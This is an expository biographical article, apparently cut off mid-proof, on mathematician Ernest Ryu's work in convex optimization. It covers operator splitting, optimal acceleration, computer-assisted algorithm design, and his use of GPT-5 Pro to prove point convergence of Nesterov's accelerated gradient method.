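# Ernest Ryu: from convex optimization at Stanford to mathematics research at UCLA and OpenAI

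## Stanford, the first UCLA post and monotone operators, 2006 to 2019

Ernest K. Ryu is an applied mathematician who works on optimization, the study of how to find the point where a function is smallest. He earned his doctorate at Stanford University in 2016, taught at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and at Seoul National University, and joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in the winter of 2025 to 2026. In 2025 he used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to find a proof about a well-known optimization algorithm from 1983, and he has since spoken publicly about what such models can do for mathematical research. By then he had spent more than ten years proving theorems about closely related algorithms without such help, so he was well placed to judge what the model contributed.

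Ryu studied at the California Institute of Technology from 2006 to 2010, earning bachelor's degrees in physics and electrical engineering. At Stanford he earned a master's degree in statistics and, in June 2016, a PhD in computational and mathematical engineering. He held a graduate fellowship from the US Department of Energy, and as he entered his third year he said that convex optimization was arguably as powerful a tool as calculus or linear algebra, but that scientists in general had not yet noticed. One of his goals was to promote it by finding applications in other fields. His dissertation fits that plan fairly well, but much of his later work concerns the algorithms themselves.

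### Convex functions and gradient descent

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. In symbols, f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y) for all x and y and every θ between 0 and 1. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that uses only the local slope cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

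A minimizer is a point where a function takes its smallest value. The function x² has one minimizer, eˣ has none because it keeps falling towards zero as x goes to minus infinity, and a function shaped like a bowl with a flat bottom has many. In the flat-bottomed case, an algorithm could in principle bring the function value down to the minimum while its iterates (the successive points it produces) keep drifting about on the flat part. Ryu's 2025 proof addresses this possibility.

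The simplest algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction in which the function falls fastest:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇f(xₖ)

Here ∇f is the gradient, the vector of slopes, and α is the step size. How large α can be depends on how sharply f curves. A convex function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, which roughly means that its upward curvature never exceeds L. Gradient descent then converges to a minimizer, if there is one, for any α between 0 and 2/L. With a larger α, it can diverge. For f(x) = x²/2, where L = 1, each step multiplies x by 1 − α, so a step size of 3 doubles the distance from the minimizer every time.

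After k steps, the gap between the current function value and the minimum is at most a constant divided by k. This rate is slow, because making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps. Accelerated methods improve the rate to 1/k², and they became Ryu's main subject after he left for Seoul.

In *Introduction and Preliminaries*, the opening chapter of their later textbook, Ryu and the UCLA mathematician Wotao Yin explain that slow methods can be useful because each iteration takes little computation. Second-order methods, which use curvature as well as slope, need few iterations and can reach machine precision. Researchers favoured them from the 1970s through the 1990s, when problems were smaller. On some of today's large problems, even one iteration of a second-order method is infeasible, while a first-order method such as gradient descent reaches a few correct digits, which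 is enough for most engineering applications. Ryu and Yin also caution that total computation depends on both the computation per iteration and the number of iterations, which advocates of particular methods often overlook.

### The dissertation

Ryu's dissertation, *Convex optimization for Monte Carlo* (2016), applied these tools to random simulation. A Monte Carlo method estimates an average by drawing random samples, and its estimates are poor when the samples that matter are rare. If an event has a probability of one in a million, a million draws will produce about one instance of it. Importance sampling instead draws from a different distribution q, under which the event is common, and weights each sample by p/q, where p is the original distribution. The estimate stays correct on average, but its variance depends heavily on q, so choosing q well is an optimization problem. In some useful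 cases the problem is convex, for instance when q is a mixture of fixed distributions and only the mixing weights can change. Ryu's main idea was to improve the sampling distribution while the simulation runs. Each iteration took little computation because he avoided calling a general-purpose solver, and he used convexity to prove that the procedure converges to the best q in the family of distributions being considered. His principal adviser was Stephen Boyd, who co-wrote the standard textbook on convex optimization; John Duchi and Art Owen also advised. The thesis won the Gene Golub Best Thesis Award.

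### Monotone operators and the resolvent

Ryu's work with Boyd that bears most on his later career is a tutorial, *A Primer on Monotone Operator Methods* (Ryu and Boyd, 2016). They showed how to derive many optimization algorithms from a single recipe, which they traced to the 1960s and 1970s. The recipe is to write the problem as a search for a zero of a monotone operator, then express that zero as a fixed point of some map and apply the map repeatedly.

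An operator A assigns to each point x a set A(x) of vectors, which may hold one vector, several or none. It is monotone if

⟨u − v, x − y⟩ ≥ 0 whenever u is in A(x) and v is in A(y),

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Moving from x to y never makes the output change in the opposite direction. On the real line, a monotone operator is simply a curve that never descends, though it may have vertical stretches. It is maximal if nobody can add another point to it without breaking the property. Maximality looks like a technicality, but without it the iterations below can run into points where the next step does not exist.

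The main examples of monotone operators come from convex functions. A convex function can have kinks, where it has no single slope, so one works with subgradients. A vector g is a subgradient of f at x if f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨g, y − x⟩ for every y, meaning that the line or plane with slope g touches the graph at x and never rises above it. For f(x) = |x|, the subgradient is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, and at zero every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. The operator ∂f, which maps each point to its set of subgradients, is monotone. If g is a subgradient at x and h is a subgradient at y, adding their two inequalities cancels the function values and leaves ⟨g − h, x − y⟩ ≥ 0.

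Minimizing f now means finding a zero of its subdifferential, which is a point x where 0 is a subgradient. At such a point, the inequality becomes f(y) ≥ f(x) for every y, so x is a minimizer. Conversely, if x is a minimizer, the same inequality shows that 0 is a subgradient at x.

To find the zero, Ryu and Boyd use the resolvent, the map (I + αA)⁻¹, where I is the identity and α is a positive step size. It maps x to the point z for which x lies in z + αA(z). If z = x, then x lies in x + αA(x), so 0 lies in A(x). The fixed points of the resolvent are therefore exactly the zeros of A. When A = ∂f, the resolvent outputs the z that minimizes f(z) + (1/2α)‖z − x‖², which balances making f small against staying near x.

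For f(x) = |x| with α = 1 and a starting point of 3, the output z must satisfy z + ∂f(z) ∋ 3. The solution is z = 2, because the slope at 2 is 1. The next application takes 2 to 1, and the one after that takes 1 to 0, because the subgradients at 0 include 1. The iteration then stays at 0, the minimizer. Ordinary gradient steps of size 1 can miss the minimizer. From 2.5, they go to 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, then alternate between 0.5 and −0.5 forever, whereas the resolvent goes to 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and stays there.

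Some monotone operators are not the gradient of any function. One example is the map that rotates every vector in the plane by 90 degrees. The inner product in the definition is always zero for this map, so it is monotone, and its only zero is the origin. A gradient-descent-type step with α = 1 multiplies the distance from the origin by √2, so the iterates spiral outwards. Applying the resolvent instead divides the distance by √2. Such rotations arise when one player minimizes a quantity that another maximizes, and they serve as counterexamples below.

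Applying the resolvent repeatedly gives the proximal point method, which converges for every maximal monotone operator that has a zero. This follows from a general fact about nonexpansive maps, which never move two points further apart. Applying such a map repeatedly may not converge. For example, rotations and reflections are nonexpansive but can keep moving a point around indefinitely. Ryu and Boyd prove that if the map is averaged with the identity, so that each step goes only part of the way, the iteration converges to a fixed point whenever one exists. After k steps, the squared error in the fixed-point equation at the best iterate so far is of order 1/k, which they call "pretty bad" as convergence rates go.

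### Splitting a sum in two

In practice the function to minimize is often a sum, say a measure of misfit plus a penalty or constraint. Each part may have an easy resolvent while the sum has a hard one. Operator splitting handles the parts separately, in turn. The classical scheme for finding a zero of A + B, where both are maximal monotone, is Douglas-Rachford splitting, which Pierre-Louis Lions and Bertrand Mercier put in this form in 1979. It keeps an auxiliary vector z and repeats four steps:

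1. Apply the resolvent of B to z, and call the result x.
2. Reflect: compute 2x − z.
3. Apply the resolvent of A to the reflected point, and call the result y.
4. Replace z by z + y − x.

If z stops changing, then x = y. The first step gives z − x as a value of αB at x, and the third gives x − z as a value of αA at x. These values sum to zero, so x solves the problem.

A small example is minimizing |x| over all numbers that are at least 2. The resolvent of the constraint is the projection that leaves numbers above 2 unchanged and moves the rest to 2. The resolvent of the absolute value, with α = 1, is the map from the example above. Starting from z = 0, the four steps give x = 2, a reflected point of 4, y = 3 and a new z of 1. From z = 1, they give x = 2, a reflected point of 3, y = 2 and z = 1 again, so the answer is x = 2. The auxiliary variable z settles at 1, which does not satisfy the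 constraint. This is normal, because the solution is the projection of z's limit.

Ryu and Boyd derive many other methods in the same way, including the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which engineers use widely and which is Douglas-Rachford splitting applied to a dual problem. They also describe finding a three-operator scheme that does not reduce to a two-operator scheme as a major open problem, and they present a breakthrough by Damek Davis and Yin. The Davis-Yin method solves 0 ∈ A(x) + B(x) + C(x), but it evaluates C directly instead of through a resolvent, and its convergence guarantee needs extra conditions on C, such as C being the gradient of a smooth convex function. It was still unknown whether a method could treat all three operators as generally as Douglas-Rachford treats two.

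### Why three operators do not work like two

Ryu took up this question at UCLA, where he was an assistant adjunct professor from July 2016 to December 2019. Lions and Mercier had raised it themselves, remarking that for three operators "the convergence seems difficult to prove". A remark like that is hard to refute, because it does not pin down what would count as a three-operator version. Ryu (2018), in *Uniqueness of DRS as the 2 Operator Resolvent-Splitting*, began by fixing the terms (DRS is Douglas-Rachford splitting). He picked out four properties of the method:

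- It uses only resolvents, addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.
- It is frugal, which means that it evaluates each resolvent once per iteration.
- It converges for every pair of maximal monotone operators and from every starting point, provided a solution exists.
- It needs no lifting: the vector z has the same dimension d as the unknown x.

For two operators in dimension 2 or higher, Ryu proved that Douglas-Rachford is the only method with all four properties, apart from trivial changes such as swapping A and B or rescaling z. Douglas-Rachford here includes versions that lengthen or shorten the last step by a factor θ between 0 and 2. He first showed that any frugal method of this type whose fixed points correspond to solutions must have the same form as Douglas-Rachford, except that the two resolvents might have different step sizes α and β. He then ruled out unequal step sizes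 with a pair of rotations in opposite directions, chosen to suit α and β, for which every iteration increases the distance from the solution by a constant factor.

For three operators the answer is no, and the result is stronger than the question required. It covers every method that iterates on a d-dimensional vector using finitely many resolvents, additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The method may use each resolvent many times with different step sizes, and it doesn't have to converge. For each such method, there are maximal monotone operators A, B and C on d-dimensional space for which the method has a fixed point that does not yield a zero of A + B + C.

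The proof relies on counting equations. A fixed point can certify a solution only if the method has evaluated all the operators at that solution. Two operators require one equation, which sets the point where the method evaluates A equal to the point where it evaluates B, and the condition that z stops changing provides it. With three operators, two equations are needed, but there is still only one condition. (Ryu allows for repeated evaluations by considering only cases where all evaluations of A fall on one point, and likewise for B and C, which still leaves one equation too few.) So some set of numbers satisfies every step of the algorithm even though the method evaluates, say, B and C at different points. The supposed solution then differs from at least one of those points, say the one for C. Nothing in the calculation depends on the value of C at the supposed solution, so Ryu makes that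 value so large or so small that the three operators cannot sum to zero there, and the algorithm still returns that point even though it is not a solution.

The impossibility theorem still holds when the operators are restricted to subdifferentials of convex functions, because its three counterexample operators are defined on the real line, where every maximal monotone operator is such a subdifferential. It does not cover methods that evaluate an operator directly, as Davis and Yin's does, or methods that adapt their coefficients as they run. The argument for the uniqueness theorem does not by itself settle the case where A and B both come from convex functions, because its diverging examples are rotations, which no convex function produces.

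The other way out is lifting, which means carrying a longer vector. The standard trick gives each operator its own copy of x, adds the constraint that the copies agree, and applies Douglas-Rachford to the enlarged problem. For three operators the algorithm then has to carry 3d numbers. Ryu found a method that carries 2d, and by the impossibility theorem d is not enough, so twofold lifting is the minimum. The method keeps two vectors z₁ and z₂ and computes

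- x₁ = the resolvent of A at z₁,
- x₂ = the resolvent of B at x₁ + z₂,
- x₃ = the resolvent of C at x₁ − z₁ + x₂ − z₂,

after which it adds θ(x₃ − x₁) to z₁ and θ(x₃ − x₂) to z₂, with θ between 0 and 1. There are now two stopping conditions, and together they force x₁ = x₂ = x₃, which is the pair of equations that the unlifted version could not supply. The method converges for all maximal monotone A, B and C whose sum has a zero, and when B = 0 it reduces to Douglas-Rachford.

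The paper appeared in the journal *Mathematical Programming* in 2020 and won the 2024 Prize for Young Researchers of the INFORMS Optimization Society, part of the main American professional body for operations research. UCLA's *Professor Ernest Ryu Awarded 2024 Young Researchers Prize* describes the result as the solution of a forty-year open problem and credits its proof techniques with prompting a series of papers by other researchers. The forty-year figure is correct counting from 1979, though a good part of Ryu's achievement seems to have been turning a loose remark into a question with a definite answer.

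### The textbook with Yin

Ryu and Yin both taught this material at UCLA and developed it into a book, which Cambridge University Press released in December 2022 with a 2023 copyright date. *Large-Scale Convex Optimization* arranges its chapters by technique instead of by algorithm. The second chapter, which overlaps heavily with the tutorial by Ryu and Boyd, introduces monotone operators, resolvents and fixed-point iteration, and derives more than a dozen methods from them, including gradient descent, Douglas-Rachford and Davis-Yin. Later chapters add one technique at a time. Rewriting a problem through its dual, or measuring distance with a different metric, yields ADMM and its relatives. Updating a randomly chosen block of coordinates yields methods suited to parallel machines, and a further chapter covers methods in which the processors don't wait for one another.

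The book is for graduate students, researchers and engineers who have had a first course in convex optimization. Ryu and Yin say they have met engineers who know only gradient descent and ADMM, and they want such readers to be able to choose or design a splitting method for their problem. They taught the material, which fills a fifteen-week course, to graduate students at UCLA and to undergraduates in Seoul. Ryu had set out to promote convex optimization by finding uses for it, but he and Yin warn instructors that the book has almost nothing on applications and that some students may find the lectures dry. The front matter carries five endorsements, including one from Boyd, Ryu's adviser, and one from Stanley Osher of UCLA, some of whose students had taken the course. Because of these connections, those two endorsements are weaker evidence of the book's quality than an independent review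 would be.

Ryu and Yin acknowledge that monotonicity is a weaker property than convexity, and that proofs that use it alone don't establish anything about function values. For gradient descent, one can use monotone operator theory to show that the squared length of the gradient shrinks like 1/k, but proving the matching result for f(xₖ) minus the minimum of f requires convexity. For most of the book, they show that methods converge without paying much attention to how fast. They discuss speed mainly in the twelfth chapter, on acceleration, which draws on the research that Ryu took up in Seoul.

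## Seoul National University and the study of acceleration, 2020 to 2024

Ryu joined Seoul National University as an assistant professor of mathematical sciences in March 2020 and stayed until the spring of 2024. He won research awards there in 2023 and an education prize from the College of Natural Science in 2024. That year he also received one of two Young Researchers Prizes from INFORMS (2024), for his Douglas-Rachford paper. He already knew that algorithms of this kind converge, and in Seoul he mostly studied how fast any such algorithm could possibly be.

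### Nesterov's method and lower bounds

To accelerate an algorithm is to change it so that its guaranteed error shrinks at a faster rate. The standard example is a method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983, now called Nesterov accelerated gradient (NAG). For an L-smooth convex function f it starts from y₀ = x₀ and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − (1/L)∇f(yₖ)

yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + (k/(k + 3))(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)

The first line is an ordinary gradient step. The second, the momentum step, pushes the point further in the direction it has just moved, with a weight that rises from 0 towards 1. Nesterov's own weights, defined by a recursion, have almost the same values. Each iteration still needs only one gradient, so the extra work is negligible.

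If x* is a minimizer, the gap between f(xₖ) and the minimum is at most 2L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(k + 1)². *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound 2L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(k + 4) for gradient descent with step size 1/L. Both bounds have the same constant factor, 2L‖x₀ − x*‖². Without it, they are about 1/10,000 and 1/100 at k = 100, and gradient descent would need about 10,000 steps to reach 1/10,000. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, and either method may do much better on a particular function.

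Ruling out a rate faster than 1/k² requires a lower bound. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (Wright, 2025) describes a lower bound as a claim that, on some problem in a given class, every algorithm in a given class needs at least a certain number of queries. For smooth convex functions, the hard problem links the coordinates in a chain. At the starting point, only the first coordinate of the gradient is nonzero, and each further gradient brings in at most one new coordinate. After k gradients, a method that moves only along combinations of the gradients it has seen has changed at most k coordinates, while the minimizer may involve more than twice as many. The remaining error is at least a constant times 1/k², so NAG is optimal up to a constant factor.

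Not every problem is this hard. The bad function depends on k and needs many dimensions, and the bound covers only algorithms that learn about f by querying it at points. As Gasnikov and colleagues explain, much of Nesterov's later work gets around such bounds by using the known structure of f.

The constant in a guarantee can matter too. Donghwan Kim and Jeffrey Fessler found a method whose guarantee is about twice as good as NAG's, and Yoel Drori proved that no method can have a better guarantee, even by a constant factor. In Seoul, Ryu and his co-authors looked for equally sharp results for monotone operators and nonexpansive maps, where there may be no function to minimize.

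### Anchoring in minimax problems

In a minimax problem, one player chooses x to make f(x, y) small and another chooses y to make it large. Machine-learning researchers face such problems when they train a model against an adversary. For z = (x, y), G(z) denotes the gradient of f with the sign of its y part reversed. If f is convex in x and concave in y, then G is monotone, and its zeros are the solutions. For f(x, y) = xy, G is the 90-degree rotation from the earlier example, where gradient steps spiral outwards.

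The classical remedy, the extragradient method of 1977, takes a trial step, evaluates G there, then returns and takes the real step using that value. It converges, but the best squared gradient norm so far is only guaranteed to shrink like 1/k. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, added a pull towards the starting point z₀:

w = zₖ + (z₀ − zₖ)/(k + 2) − αG(zₖ)

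zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + (z₀ − zₖ)/(k + 2) − αG(w)

This pull is the anchor. It damps the circling that slows the other methods, even though the starting point is usually a poor guess, and it fades as k grows. Momentum has roughly the opposite effect, so Yoon and Ryu regard anchoring as a separate mechanism, at least on the surface.

Suppose G changes by at most L times the distance moved, and take α = 1/(8L). Then

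‖∇f(zₖ)‖² ≤ 260L²‖z₀ − z*‖²/(k + 1)²

where z* is a solution. A version with slightly varying step sizes reduces the constant from 260 to 27, with (k + 1)(k + 2) in the denominator. These were the first 1/k² guarantees for this problem, and they apply to the latest iterate, so there is no need to average the iterates or remember the best one. Yoon and Ryu also proved that no deterministic gradient-based algorithm can guarantee less than L²‖z₀ − z*‖²/(2⌊k/2⌋ + 1)², which is of order 1/k² as well. Because each iteration of their method evaluates G twice, they put the remaining gap between the two bounds at a factor of nearly 100. Sucheol Lee and Donghwan Kim soon replaced the 27 by 4, which narrowed the gap to 16.

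The result depends on measuring error by the gradient norm. Another common measure is the duality gap, which is roughly how much the players could still gain by changing their choices. The extragradient method with averaging already attains the best possible order for the duality gap, 1/k, so anchoring cannot improve on that order.

### The exact answer for fixed-point iterations

For fixed-point problems Ryu and Jisun Park closed the gap completely. Let T be a nonexpansive map, and measure the error of y by its squared residual ‖y − T(y)‖². The anchored iteration, which Benjamin Halpern introduced in 1967, is, with suitable weights,

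yₖ₊₁ = y₀/(k + 2) + (k + 1)T(yₖ)/(k + 2)

Take T to be the counterclockwise 90-degree rotation of the plane, whose only fixed point is the origin, and start from (1, 0). Plain iteration goes to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0), and circles forever. The anchored iteration behaves quite differently:

| k | Plain iteration | Anchored iteration | Anchored distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
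| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.71 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1/3) | 0.33 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (1/5, 0) | 0.2 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | (1/6, 1/6) | 0.24 |

When T is linear, yₖ is the average of the first k + 1 points of the plain iteration, so points on opposite sides of the circle cancel. The anchored iterate reaches the solution at k = 3 and then leaves it, because the anchor still pulls towards (1, 0). But its distance from the origin is at most √2/(k + 1), which tends to zero.

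Park and Ryu (2022), in *Exact Optimal Accelerated Complexity for Fixed-Point Iterations*, established the best possible guarantee. If y* is a fixed point of T, then after N evaluations of T the anchored iteration satisfies

‖y_N − T(y_N)‖² ≤ 4‖y₀ − y*‖²/(N + 1)²

and for every deterministic method there is a nonexpansive map on which the squared residual is at least the same quantity, including the 4. The upper bound was already known. Shoham Sabach and Shimrit Shtern had proved a 1/N² rate in 2017, and Felix Lieder had improved its constant by a factor of 16. Park and Ryu's contribution here was the lower bound, about 80 times stronger than the previous one. In the rotation example the upper bound holds with equality at k = 1, 5, 9 and so on.

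The proof of the upper bound uses the fact that every nonexpansive T can be written as 2J − I, where J is the resolvent of a maximal monotone operator A. Let xₖ = J(yₖ₋₁) and gₖ = yₖ₋₁ − xₖ, which is a value of A at xₖ and equals half the residual of yₖ₋₁. The quantity k²‖gₖ‖² + k⟨gₖ, xₖ − y₀⟩ starts at zero and never increases, so k‖gₖ‖² ≤ ⟨gₖ, y₀ − xₖ⟩. By monotonicity, the right-hand side is at most ⟨gₖ, y₀ − y*⟩, which is at most ‖gₖ‖‖y₀ − y*‖. Dividing by ‖gₖ‖ gives ‖gₖ‖ ≤ ‖y₀ − y*‖/k, which is the theorem with k = N + 1.

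For the lower bound, Park and Ryu constructed a map that works like the chain above. Take y₀ = 0 in a space of N + 1 dimensions, let R be the desired distance to the fixed point, and set c = 2R/√(N + 1). The map is

T(x₁, …, x_{N+1}) = (c − x_{N+1}, x₁, …, x_N)

The worst-case map shifts every coordinate along by one place, so each evaluation brings in one new coordinate. After N evaluations, a method that only combines the residuals computed so far leaves the last coordinate of y_N at zero. The entries of T(y_N) − y_N then add up to c. A vector of N + 1 entries with that sum has length at least c/√(N + 1) = 2R/(N + 1), and squaring this gives the bound. For N = 1, the map is again a 90-degree rotation, about a different centre. A further argument, in which the map adapts to the method's queries, extends the result to all deterministic methods in dimension 2N or more.

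The anchored iteration has an optimal worst-case guarantee, but other methods can be faster on particular problems. On the 90-degree rotation, the older averaged iteration, which moves halfway from y to T(y), converges much faster because it divides the distance by √2 at every step. It does poorly when the rotation angle is small. With an angle of about 11.4 degrees and a starting distance of 1, its squared residual after 100 steps is about 0.015, while the anchored iteration's is guaranteed to be at most 0.0004.

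Park and Ryu also tested a version that periodically restarts from its current point. It reduced the residual faster than the standard algorithms in medical image reconstruction, optimal transport and a decentralized estimation problem. But they warn that users often care about other measures, such as the function value or how badly a solution violates the constraints, and that a smaller residual doesn't necessarily mean faster progress on those.

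### Computer-assisted algorithm design

Nesterov's proof shows that his method is fast but gives little idea why. In *Acceleration Methods*, d'Aspremont, Scieur and Taylor (2021) write that acceleration was long "regarded as somewhat of a mystery". They credit the performance estimation problem, a technique by Drori and Marc Teboulle, with making the design of fast methods more systematic. It treats the search for the best algorithm as an optimization problem. Park and Ryu relied heavily on the technique to find their algorithms.

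Das Gupta, Van Parys and Ryu (2022), in *Branch-and-Bound Performance Estimation Programming*, split this into an inner and an outer problem. The inner problem takes a method with fixed step sizes and looks for the function on which it does worst. A function has infinitely many values, but the method only sees it at the points it visits. So one can replace the function by a finite list of points xᵢ, gradients gᵢ and values fᵢ, and require for every pair that

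fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + ⟨gⱼ, xᵢ − xⱼ⟩ + ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²/(2L)

These inequalities hold exactly when some L-smooth convex function fits the list. If the space has enough dimensions, the inner problem becomes a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves reliably. Its dual solution assigns a weight to each inequality, and adding the inequalities with those weights proves the method's guarantee.

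The outer problem is to choose the step sizes that give the best worst case. It is usually not convex, because the step sizes multiply the unknown weights. Earlier researchers discarded some of the inequalities or used heuristics, and often needed a separate lower bound to check whether the result was optimal. Das Gupta and colleagues kept every inequality and solved the nonconvex problem by branch and bound, which divides the possible values of the unknowns into regions, computes a limit on how good a solution in each region could be, and discards the regions that cannot beat the best solution so far. They started from gradient descent and improved it with a local solver before running the global search. The local solver often found the optimum, and the global search then mainly certified it. By tailoring the search to this problem, they cut running times from hours to seconds and from weeks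 to minutes.

In one test they minimized the worst-case squared gradient norm after five steps, for functions with L = 1 and a small amount of strong convexity (a guaranteed minimum curvature). The optimal method reached 0.0025, compared with 0.0159 for gradient descent and 0.0085 for the best existing accelerated method tested. Another accelerated method, which is exactly optimal for a different error measure, did worse than gradient descent, at 0.0451. The paper won a student prize from the INFORMS Computing Society by unanimous decision of the committee.

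The output is a table of step sizes for one particular number of steps, and even five steps required 114 unknowns. Someone still has to find the general formula and turn the numerical weights into a proof that works for every N. The optimality certificate also applies only to methods with predetermined step sizes and assumes a technical duality condition that usually holds.

### Optimal methods are not unique

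After the 2022 theorem, it was natural to think of anchoring as the correct way to accelerate fixed-point iterations. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Acceleration for Minimax and Fixed-Point Problems is Not Unique*, a group that included Ryu, found that it is one of infinitely many. Their main alternative has no anchor. With a total of N − 1 evaluations fixed in advance, it computes

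yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + ((N − k − 1)/(N − k))(T(yₖ) − T(yₖ₋₁))

where T(y₋₁) stands for y₀. Its last iterate has exactly the same guarantee as the anchored one. For the rotation above with N = 4, it goes from (1, 0) to (1/4, 3/4), then (−1/4, 1/4) and finally (0, 0). The anchored iteration took a different route to the same third point, and the two methods always end at the same place when T is linear. Yoon and colleagues also found a counterpart for minimax problems that matches Lee and Kim's rate.

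In November 2025, after Ryu had returned to UCLA, Yoon, Ryu and Grimmer (2025), in *H-invariance theory*, described every exactly optimal fixed-point method with predetermined step sizes. Their conditions are a set of polynomial equations in the step sizes together with some inequalities. With two evaluations, and with rₖ = yₖ − T(yₖ), such a method has the form

y₁ = y₀ − a r₀

y₂ = y₁ − b r₀ − c r₁

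The equations are a + b + c = 1 and ac = 1/3. Anchoring has a = 1/2 and c = 2/3, its alternative has a = 2/3 and c = 1/2, and both have b = −1/6.

Anchoring is, however, the only method of this type that is optimal at every step. A method that is also optimal after its first evaluation must have a = 1/2, and the equations then determine b and c. Yoon, Ryu and Grimmer proved the same uniqueness for any number of steps. Being optimal at every step helps anyone who doesn't know in advance how long the algorithm will run. *Optimal Oracle Complexity of Dual Halpern Iteration in Normed Spaces* (2026) continues work on the alternative, giving a direct convergence proof for spaces where distance need not come from an inner product.

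### Low-rank fine-tuning

Ryu also worked on the theory of deep learning, where the functions are usually not convex. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large language model with fewer resources by freezing each weight matrix and training a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. This product makes the training problem nonconvex even when the original problem is convex. In *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024), Uijeong Jang, Jason Lee and Ryu studied the case where fine-tuning changes the model so little that its output depends almost linearly on the weights. They proved that with N training examples, a rank of order √N is enough to remove every local minimum that is not global. In a 2025 successor, Junsu Kim, Jaeyeon Kim and Ryu dropped the strong assumption of near-linearity. They found that training ends either at a global minimum of low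 rank and small size or at a clearly different solution of high rank and large size. They argued that the usual practice of starting the correction at zero and penalizing large weights favours the global minimum.

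## Return to UCLA and the proof found with GPT-5 Pro, 2024 to January 2026

Ryu returned to UCLA in the fall of 2024 as an assistant professor of mathematics, and in 2025 he won a Sloan Research Fellowship, an award for early-career scientists. He continued to work on acceleration. Over three evenings in October 2025, he worked with ChatGPT on a question about Nesterov's method that he had earlier failed to answer on his own, and the result brought him attention outside optimization.

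### Testing ChatGPT

Ryu had been trying out ChatGPT since 2023. According to OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026), he first tested whether it could turn scheduling problems stated in words into precise optimization models. A baseball season, for example, has hard constraints, such as no team playing two games at once, and softer ones, such as rest days for travel. The 2023 model sometimes left constraints out, and it failed on large schedules. It did better with unstated constraints. In OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025), Ryu recalls that when he asked it to schedule a meeting across time zones, it took into account that nobody wants to meet between midnight and 6 a.m.

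In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Ryu posted a thread about it on X. Around that time he found that newer models reliably solved the kinds of scheduling problems he had tried before. He began asking ChatGPT for proofs while writing lectures, mostly for results he knew were true but whose proofs he could not recall offhand.

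In August he wrote another thread, about a result in his own field. When gradient descent runs on an L-smooth convex function with a small enough step size, the function value falls at every step. Researchers had proved that, for step sizes up to 1/L, each drop is also no larger than the one before, so the plot of f(xₖ) against k is a convex curve. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave their paper to GPT-5 Pro, which proved the result for step sizes up to 1.5/L. People had by then reached 1.75/L, so the model had improved on the first version of the paper but not on the best known result. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), where Bubeck describes the experiment, lists it among independent rediscoveries of known results.

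### The open question

NAG's 1/k² guarantee covers only the function values. Point convergence means that the iterates also converge to one minimizer. If a convex function of finitely many variables has a single minimizer, this follows from the convergence of the function values. But if it has many, like a bowl with a flat bottom, momentum might keep carrying the iterates back and forth. Gradient descent has point convergence, so the question was whether it still holds with acceleration.

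Earlier researchers had proved point convergence for a variant with slightly less momentum, in which the weight k/(k + 3) becomes k/(k + α) for some α above 3. For α = 3, they had proofs only in one dimension or under extra assumptions on f. OpenAI describes the problem as forty years old, which is the age of the algorithm. Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen (2025), in *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes*, attribute the conjecture to Hedy Attouch and co-authors about a decade earlier, which probably better reflects how long specialists had been working on it.

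### The proof in continuous time

Ryu began with the Nesterov ODE, a differential equation that Weijie Su, Boyd and Emmanuel Candès had derived by letting NAG's steps shrink towards zero. If X(t) is the position at time t and dots denote time derivatives, the equation is

Ẍ + (3/t)Ẋ + ∇f(X) = 0

It behaves roughly like a ball that starts from rest and rolls over the landscape f, with friction 3/t that fades over time. The 3, called the damping, corresponds to the 3 in NAG's momentum weight.

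The proof by Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, uses a standard energy function, one for each minimizer z:

E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½‖tẊ + 2(X − z)‖²

Here f* is the minimum value of f. Differentiating E_z and substituting the ODE gives

dE_z/dt = 2t(f(X) − f* − ⟨∇f(X), X − z⟩)

The function is convex, so its tangent plane at X lies below its graph at z, and the bracket is never positive. E_z therefore never increases. Since it is also never negative, it converges to a finite limit. Earlier researchers knew this much, and it is enough to prove the 1/t² rate for the function values.

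It also keeps the trajectory bounded. The derivative of t²(X − z) is t(tẊ + 2(X − z)), whose length is at most some constant M times t. Integrating gives ‖X − z‖ ≤ M/2.

A bounded trajectory must have at least one cluster point, meaning a point that it comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. Every cluster point is a minimizer, because f(X) tends to f*. If there is only one, the trajectory converges to it. Suppose, then, that there are two, z₁ and z₂. Expanding the square in the energy gives

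E_z = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½t²‖Ẋ‖² + 2‖X − z‖² + t(d/dt)‖X − z‖²

The first two terms are the hard ones. They stay bounded, but it is difficult to show that they settle down. They do not depend on z, however, so they cancel when one energy is subtracted from the other. Write D for ‖X − z₁‖² − ‖X − z₂‖² and H for the difference between the two energies. What remains is a linear equation:

tD′ + 2D = H

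H has a limit, because both energies do. Multiplying by t turns the left side into the derivative of t²D, so

D(t) = (1/t²)∫₀ᵗ sH(s) ds

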